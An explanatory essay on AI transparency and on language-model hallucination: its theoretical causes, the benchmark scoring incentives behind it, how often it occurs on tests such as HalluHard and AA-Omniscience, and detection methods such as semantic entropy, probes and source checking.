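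In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords declared that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people don't meet this standard themselves, and they use judges as an example. A judge may settle on the outcome that seems fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, although that view may rest on little more than an impression. Even when a judge lists the factors behind a sentence, how her brain weighed them remains hidden.

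On one view, algorithms should give the sort of explanation people give, and the standard should depend on what is at stake rather than on whether a person or a machine decides. For example, a driver might learn from an insurer's program that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. She doesn't need to see the program's weights, just as she wouldn't need a scan of a human underwriter's brain.

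This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's workings, but it is weaker against Koskinen's reply that science does not accept a claim because of what went on in somebody's head. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she then has to support it with evidence that others can examine. If a network's output is the only support for a claim, there may be no separate evidence to examine.

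Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are as opaque as machines but argues that their opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much alike and other people have long experience of them. AI systems are built from different data, have different goals and change quickly. Hill gives the example of a machine that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Hospitals know roughly how a tired radiologist goes wrong and can arrange a second reading. Image classifiers can make less familiar mistakes, such as labelling a scene a toaster because of a sticker, which we would not expect from a radiologist.

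Hill asserts this uniformity without measuring it, and people's familiar biases have done a great deal of harm. Researchers can also run a model on the same case a thousand times, changing a single detail each time, which no human judge would agree to. That can make some of a model's errors predictable too. But hospitals that use the same model will all repeat its mistakes, whereas radiologists will at least sometimes disagree with one another. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

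People can also answer questions about their decisions, although their answers are often wrong. Johansson and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. This supports Zerilli and his colleagues. But when the volunteers saw the same pair again, they kept choosing the face they had defended. Giving reasons had apparently changed their preference. A doctor who says she decided against surgery because of the patient's age puts herself under pressure to treat the next patient of that age in the same way, and her colleagues can object if she doesn't. A separate program that explains a network's outputs does not influence the network in this way.

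Unlike a doctor, who can lose her licence, a model faces no penalty for being wrong. Zerilli and his colleagues answer that people need penalties only because they face temptations, which machines do not. That seems right about dishonesty, but penalties also give a doctor a reason to be careful and to admit when she is unsure, and knowing this can give her patient some reassurance. A model's confident answer offers no such reassurance unless tests have shown that its confident answers are usually right.

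### Models that answer questions about themselves

Koskinen and Duede wrote mainly about models that output a label or a number. A conversational model can also give reasons and respond to objections, so it differs less from an expert. Suppose a user asks why two drugs are dangerous together, and the model explains that one slows the breakdown of the other and cites a trial. A pharmacologist can check both points. If they are correct, they support the claim even if they played no part in how the model produced it, just as the chemist's evidence does not depend on her dream. Hardwig's chain then ends, as it should, with a person who has the evidence. This doesn't help when the model can give few reasons to check, as when it judges from a photograph that a mole is harmless.

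Questions about the model itself are harder. If the user asks how it arrived at its answer, the reply comes from the same opaque process, and only experiments can show whether such replies are accurate. A doctor's account of her own thinking may be no more accurate, but she remains answerable for it afterwards. A model's stated reason can affect its later answers in the same conversation, because the model takes the earlier text as input. But it doesn't change the model's weights, and another user's conversation normally starts without it.

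A language model still lacks the background that people share, and conversation makes this easier to overlook. A person who can discuss a disease fluently, with the right terms and references, has usually studied it. A language model learns to write this way from human text, and it can write just as fluently about an article that does not exist. The signs people use to recognise an expert are therefore less useful with a language model, even though it shows more of them than a classifier does.

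Models and human experts still differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A model has no licence or reputation of its own to lose, so any penalty falls on the company that runs it or the person who used it. Hardwig's layman was entitled to ask whether the expert had a stake in the answer. With a model, he has to ask this about the company, and find out whether it published the bad test results as well as the good ones.

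## Why do models hallucinate?

Language models produce fluent falsehoods partly because their training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their own, the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such answers to two stages in a model's development.

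Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then adjust it in post-training to give useful answers, often by rewarding outputs that score well. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Post-training could remove many of them, but the usual ways of grading models discourage this.

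### Generating text and recognising errors

Imagine a test in which a model reads plausible statements and labels each one valid or invalid. A model that only ever generates valid statements must in effect be able to pass this test, since it has to avoid every invalid statement that it might have produced. If the training data give no way of telling the true statements from the false ones, the model will fail the test, and it will also generate errors. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds for any base model trained on valid text:

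err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them.
- err is the probability that the model's output belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Half the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.
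- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above that threshold, and compare the total probability the model gives them with the share of real text they make up. δ is the difference.

The proof is short. Twice the misclassification rate equals the share of real text at or below the threshold plus the fraction of wrong statements above it. The model gives each wrong statement above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so that fraction can't exceed the total probability of those statements. The share of real text at or below the threshold is within δ of the probability that the model puts there. Valid statements get at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, and the rest goes to wrong statements. The model's probabilities for wrong statements on both sides of the threshold add up to err, so 2 × err_iiv is at most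 err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the bound.

Suppose, for example, that a body of text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and that the training sample includes only 800 of those birthdays. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. A well-fitted base model gives each of the 800 birthdays in the sample a probability of 1/1,000. It has names but no dates for the other 200 people, so it spreads the remaining fifth of its probability evenly over all 365 days for each person. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

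On the test, this model rejects all the false statements but also rejects the 200 true ones it never met. It is wrong about 20% of the valid half and none of the invalid half, so err_iiv is 10%. The 800 familiar statements make up 80% of the real text and get 80% of the model's probability, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore

err ≥ (2 × 10%) − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so in this case the bound gives away almost nothing.

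The result matters because pretraining tends to make δ small. The loss in pretraining is the average of −log(probability) over the real text. If a group of statements made up 80% of the text but got only 70% of the model's probability, raising their probabilities would lower the loss, so training would adjust the weights to do that. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling is exactly δ, so a model that has reached a minimum has a δ near zero. The falsehoods therefore come from fitting the text well. They are commonly explained by the model producing one word at a time, but they do not depend on it.

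Models can make errors because they lack facts or because they are badly suited to a task. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 always answered two or three. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and correctly counted one. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, but under the definition used here, these copied errors are not hallucinations.

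### Facts that appear only once

In the birthday example, the number of missing facts was known. Real developers can't count the facts missing from their data, but they can estimate them with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. This is because a sighting picked at random from the 100 has a 20% chance of being her only record of that species, in which case the species would have been new to her given the other 99.

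Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary.

The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the 20%. The first is δ, and the second is 2/364 for birthdays, or about half a percentage point. The third is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is also about half a point at a billion examples, but at 10,000 it is 90 points and the theorem gives no useful minimum. The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models hallucinate at a rate no higher than roughly 20%, so nobody could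 prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

This extends an earlier theorem by two of the same researchers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that generates statements without any prompt. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

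Here M is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once among n training documents. The theorem assumes that every document is true and contains at most one fact, that the world does not change, and that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. It also assumes what Kalai and Vempala call regularity, which in its simplest version means that, given the training data, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true.

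Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generates. Sums are different because a model can learn the rule and get a new sum right. Invented references to books and articles are the best-known kind of hallucination, but the theorem does not explain them. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles.

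### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the 200 missing birthdays. Whether it does depends partly on the scoring. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and they think it may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes some made-up details.

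They propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is c then scores on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The 30% guess now scores 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8, so the model does better to abstain. With an 80% chance of being right it would score 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2, and should answer.

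Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Earlier research on hallucination did too, but mostly without stating the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a model can then follow one policy that is best at every threshold, which is to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model that often abstains outscores one that usually guesses. The researchers also want the main tests that developers already compete on to adopt this scoring, because they think a separate hallucination test would do little while all the others kept rewarding guesses.

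The way a test is scored can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each mistake lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

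The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but how much hallucination it explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show what the tests reward, but they did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring, and OpenAI's two models probably differ in many other ways. Public tests also affect a model only through how its developers respond to them. The argument applies more directly when developers use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in post-training, because the model's weights then move towards whatever scores best.

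Changing the scoring rule has drawbacks too. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, points out that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both theoretical papers, says in the same article that pretraining could also penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but warns that this might have other undesirable effects. Letting a model search the web helps with missing facts, but if the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing.

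A model that has learned to abstain can still misjudge when to do so. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the company's model Claude has internal circuits that make it decline questions by default, and that these circuits switch off when it has enough information to answer. Some hallucinations occurred when a person's name was familiar enough to switch off the circuits, even though Claude had little information about the person.

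### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that would never hallucinate. It would look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. Commentators often draw a broader conclusion from the theorems, that language models will always hallucinate. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads the 2025 paper as showing that hallucinations are inherent in the models' statistical architecture.

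Such a system escapes the bound by being miscalibrated. In the birthday example, suppose post-training takes the 20% of probability that was spread over the 200 missing birthdays and moves it to the answer "I don't know". The model now makes no errors. But "I don't know" never appeared in the text, so giving it 20% of the probability raises δ from zero to 20%. The bound becomes 20% − 0.3% − 20%, which is below zero and so permits a model with no errors. The theorem rules out a model that imitates the text closely, covers facts it has not learned, and still makes no mistakes.

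Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since all the training statements are true, and a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability. Let K be the largest possible number of facts, and |U| the number of statements missing from the training data. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, each has a chance of at most K/|U|, because at most K of them can be facts. A model that gives any nonzero probability to an unseen statement therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated.

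Das and Srivastava also give a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. If at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, and a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, then there is at least a 99% chance that falsehoods make up 9% or more of its output. Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the training set grows unless they add an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, which left open the possibility that enough data might eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't need that assumption and doesn't depend on the size of the training set. More data can still help by leaving fewer unseen statements for the model to produce, but those it does produce are no more likely to be true.

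The weak point is the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays and lunches, but not where there is a pattern to learn. A model that correctly adds two numbers nobody has added before has innovated without saying anything false. The framework also counts a sentence that could never occur in its source text as a hallucination, even if the sentence is true. Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose and fell together. But they counted a generated text as a "hallucination" if judges did not accept it as a review, which is closer to nonsense than to a plausible falsehood. Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

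Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable come from the theory of computation. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define a "truth" on which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. But they built this truth to contradict the models, and the proof does not show that models must be wrong about questions people care about.

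Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it made only finitely many errors, adding a table of corrections would produce an algorithm that was always right. This proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A system could instead run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't, and never be wrong, though it would often be unhelpful. A third argument, that a finite model cannot store unlimited facts, also assumes that the model must always answer, but a model could decline questions about facts it has not stored.

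These results establish that no model can answer every question and always be right. A model that is allowed to abstain faces the practical difficulty of separating what it has learned from what it would be guessing. Whenever it abstains unnecessarily, it withholds a correct answer.

### Smoothing between clusters

Programs that generate images and molecular structures also hallucinate. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, has produced detailed structure where none exists, and some medical imaging models have added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone. Rathkopf (2025) gives these examples in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* and notes that the theorems about language models do not straightforwardly apply to such systems. Many of them are diffusion models, which do not write a sequence of words. During training, developers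 add random noise to real examples and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from noise and removes it in many small steps.

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model hallucinates when the distribution of its training data is known exactly. The training data were 50,000 numbers in three clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The point halfway between two neighbouring clusters is ten standard deviations from both, so real data practically never fall there. When the researchers drew 100 million numbers from the trained model, some lay in the gaps between clusters.

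At each step, a diffusion model uses an estimate of the score function, which gives the direction in which the data become more probable. In the last stages of cleaning, the true score switches abruptly at 1.5, pointing down towards 1 for numbers slightly below it and up towards 2 for numbers slightly above. The network learned a smoother curve that changes direction gradually, so it pushes numbers near the midpoint too weakly, and some never reach either cluster. When Aithal and colleagues generated numbers with the true score instead of the learned one, none landed in the gaps, which is good evidence that the smoothing caused the errors.

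More training data made these errors rarer, as did widening one gap by moving the third cluster from 3 to 4. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the false points appeared only between nearest neighbours. A language model that fitted its training text well would still invent birthdays, because the text does not contain the answer. But the data in these experiments did show where the gaps were, and a network that learned the score exactly would have left them empty.

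Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on small images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its outputs had two of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands produced some with missing fingers and others with six to eight. One popular explanation is that hands are small or half hidden in training pictures, but that can't be the cause here because the photographs showed whole hands on a plain white background. Smoothing is a less certain cause for hands than for shapes. Nobody knows the true score function for photographs of hands, so the researchers could not repeat their check and rely on the resemblance between an extra finger and an extra square.

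They also noticed that the model's prediction of the finished output keeps changing in the late steps when the output is heading into a gap between known clusters. By discarding the most unstable outputs, they removed about 95% of the false ones in the artificial data sets while keeping at least 95% of the good ones. For hands, they removed 80% of the false outputs and kept 81% of the good ones. Rathkopf objects that in science, an output between known clusters might be a mistake or a discovery, and the filter would discard both. He is more concerned with "corrosive" hallucinations, which mislead in substance and are hard to anticipate.

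### The dispute over the word

Around 2000, computer vision researchers used "face hallucination" to describe a useful technique for adding detail to a blurred picture of a face. In 2015, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote that his language model had "hallucinated" a link that did not exist, and newspapers began using the word for such errors after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas a language model that invents a birthday has not misperceived anything. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word makes ordinary errors sound like quirks of a personality. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that it makes models seem crazy or incomprehensible, and compares them to a pupil who guesses in an exam because wrong answers are not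 penalised. The difference, according to the essay, is that a pupil would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay with sources. The comparison suits the argument about grading well, but is less apt for an image model that draws a sixth finger, because that model was not asked a question and could not leave a blank.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models produce "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. On their view, language models are similarly indifferent to truth, so even their true statements are true only by accident. This describes the goal of pretraining fairly well, because the loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the real text, not on whether that text was true. It is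 harder to apply to a model whose developers have since rewarded it for correct answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were correct, which would be odd if truth made no difference to how it produced them.

"Bullshit" suggests an attitude and "hallucination" suggests an experience, and it is doubtful that a model has either. Some writers prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication". The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie have suggested "undesirable output", which avoids psychology but would also cover a rude reply or a badly formatted table. Rathkopf agrees that the comparison with human perception is misleading but keeps "hallucination", arguing that it is already widely used and that a new word would make a difficult discussion harder to follow.

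## How often do models hallucinate, and can it be detected?

Hallucination rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and what they count as an error. On LongFact, a test about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1%. On the harder test that Fan, Delsad and colleagues introduced in *HALLUHARD* (2026), the standard GPT-5 model averages 72%.

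### Claims that need a source

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

A judging program takes up to five claims from each answer and checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the program checks the whole answer instead and flags it once if it installs, imports or calls software that does not exist, whether it contains one invented function or ten.

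Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30%. Without search, its rate was 60%. The effect of search varied widely by field. Search cut the rate from 84% to 30% on research questions and from 86% to 29% on medical ones, but only from 45% to 33% in law. In programming, the rate rose slightly with search, from 26% to 29%.

Search was also better at removing false references than at removing unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference fell from 38.6% to 7%, while the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Nearly all the claims with a false reference also had unsupported content, so about 45% of all claims without search, and 23% with it, cited a real source that did not support them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, the set of factual questions mentioned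 earlier, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA's makers had asked for answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues suspect that models get titles right because titles appear all over the web, whereas a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models they tested could not open PDF files from the links they found.

An unsupported claim can still be true, since the model may have cited the wrong paper for it. HalluHard's rates therefore probably overstate how many claims were false.

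Larger and newer models hallucinated less. The rate was 85% for GPT-5's smallest version and 59% for the later GPT-5.2. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn of a conversation came up again later. In a separate experiment with short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers the researchers had made up, but gave more false answers about obscure real ones. This fits the argument that models guess when a guess has some chance of being right.

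The models in these tests date from 2025, and later ones seem to have improved a good deal on references. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with prompts that had once exposed 50 different quirks. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that do not exist. That result covers only whether a source exists, the first of HalluHard's two checks, and a model can pass it and still misreport what its sources contain.

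### When a model does not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes much lower figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models get one attempt at each without any tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company defines the hallucination rate as

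wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This formula leaves out correct answers. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that declined 96 questions and answered the other four wrongly would have a rate of 4%.

The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Neither figure is the share of the model's answers that are false. To find that share, one can use the net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54. If it answered a share *a* correctly, it answered 0.11 × (1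 − *a*) wrongly, so

*a* − 0.11 × (1 − *a*) = 0.54, which gives *a* ≈ 0.59

The other shares follow from these, with some rounding:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 68% | 59% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 22% | 5% |
| Questions declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly (the published "hallucination rate") | 69% | 11% |
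| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers together | 24% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon would probably be safer for someone who can't check each answer, though others might prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

The last row is the closest to what HalluHard measures, because it counts errors among the claims the model made. But one test's figures can't be converted into the other's. HalluHard uses long answers with citations and counts a true claim with the wrong source as an error. AA-Omniscience uses questions with a single answer, and its published rate depends mostly on how readily a model declines to answer.

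Results on AA-Omniscience have clearly improved since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test. At launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The leading models now give far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the company has removed the questions that had become too easy.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Readers cannot tell from a low average hallucination rate which sentences are false. The model produces true and false sentences by the same calculation, and they look alike. Because the model is opaque, readers also cannot see which sentences had support in the training text and which did not.

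Asking again can help, as it would have with the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method that turns this kind of disagreement into a number, called semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A program puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

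H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a user asks where an obscure composer died and samples ten answers. Five mean that he died in Graz, three say Linz and two say Vienna. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, about 0.33 if nine were Graz and one was Linz, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The user picks a cut-off, ideally by testing the method on questions with known answers, and distrusts any answer that scores above it.

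The program groups answers by meaning because models word the same answer differently each time. If it compared only the wording, ten rewordings of one answer, such as "He died in Graz" and "Graz is where he died", would score 2.30. The grouping can still go wrong when one answer is vaguer than another. "He died in Graz" implies "he died in Austria", but the reverse does not hold, so the program would put the two in separate groups and record a disagreement that doesn't exist. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name any Austrian composer, can also get a high score when every answer is correct.

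Long answers need a different procedure, since two essays will hardly ever imply each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time against 25 fresh answers, which a program sorts by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. But if all 25 answers contradict the claim, they fall into one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all supported it. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that also compares samples, would catch that case because it looks for contradictions directly.

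### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy works well for the missing birthdays in the previous section. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will give ten different dates in ten attempts about 88% of the time, and the score will be close to the maximum. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Models fairly often repeat the same hallucination each time they are asked. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a small open model, Llama 3 8B. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Their semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a correct answer that the model gives every time, so any cut-off that caught them would flag every answer. The proposed remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain,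 but this can't do much about an error of which the model is, in effect, certain.

Some repeated errors come from a misleading association in the question. For example, a weak model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two words often appear together, even though its training text also contained the right answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examines such cases with a counterfactual test, which changes parts of the question and measures how the model's preference between the right and wrong answers shifts. The direction of the shift matters as well as its size, because one phrase may push the model towards the error while another pushes it away from it.

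Rephrasing the question is simpler and needs no access to the model's probabilities. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that recur however the question is phrased. If rephrasing produces the right answer, the model must already have had the information. Rephrasing can therefore expose some errors that look stable when a program repeats the original question. If an error recurs under every phrasing, the answers don't disagree, so finding it requires evidence from outside the model's answers.

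(The vocabulary here is a trap. Farquhar and his colleagues used "confabulation" for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the word for errors that recur under every phrasing. A detector that is good at finding "confabulations" in one sense may be useless for them in the other.)

### Reading uncertainty inside the network

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as producing one. A probe takes less. It is a small formula that estimates whether an answer is wrong from the network's activations, the outputs of its internal units as it processes a text. Many probes have the same form as the rent formula, multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. Researchers fit the weights using recorded activations for many answers they have already marked right or wrong.

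*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short history of these methods. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues built probes that estimate semantic entropy without the repeated sampling. Later researchers built probes for long texts, and others built probes that predict from the question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. A system with this last kind of probe could decline the question or pass it to a person before writing an answer.

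A probe fitted to semantic entropy will tend to miss errors that the model makes consistently, because those errors have low semantic entropy. A probe fitted to right and wrong answers might do better, but only if the activations differ when the model is wrong. If the model learned a popular myth as firmly as it learned a fact, there may be no such difference. Distribution shift is also a problem, since a probe fitted to trivia questions may not work on medical ones. Most people who use a commercial model cannot see its activations, so they depend on the company to run the probe and report the result.

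### Checking against sources

Checking a claim against an outside source can catch an error even when the model repeats it consistently. HalluHard's judge does this by taking a claim and its reference from the answer, writing search queries and collecting up to five results per search. It runs at most five searches, stopping earlier if a language model decides that the evidence is sufficient. It then downloads the most promising pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages, and compares the claim with them. An older checker called SAFE read only search-result snippets, so it could reject a true claim because the evidence was further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet was ambiguous.

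Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers. The judge's verdicts matched the students' joint verdicts 97% of the time on whether the reference was genuine, and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Because the sample was small, the 87.9% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The students agreed with each other on only 92.5% of the claims about support, so no automatic checker could have matched both of them every time.

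Checking claims against sources fails when the source is wrong, when nobody has written the fact down, or when the relevant document is behind a paywall. In the last two cases, the judge cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one it failed to find. The judge also uses a language model to compare the claim with the text, and that model can misinterpret the text in the same way as the model it is checking.

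Developers also use retrieval to prevent errors, by having the model search a collection of documents before it writes. The model can still describe a real judgment incorrectly after retrieving it. Several legal research products that search databases of real cases hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

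### Fabricated citations

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) calls the fake citation the best-known mistake of AI in legal work. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which filings contained AI hallucinations. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

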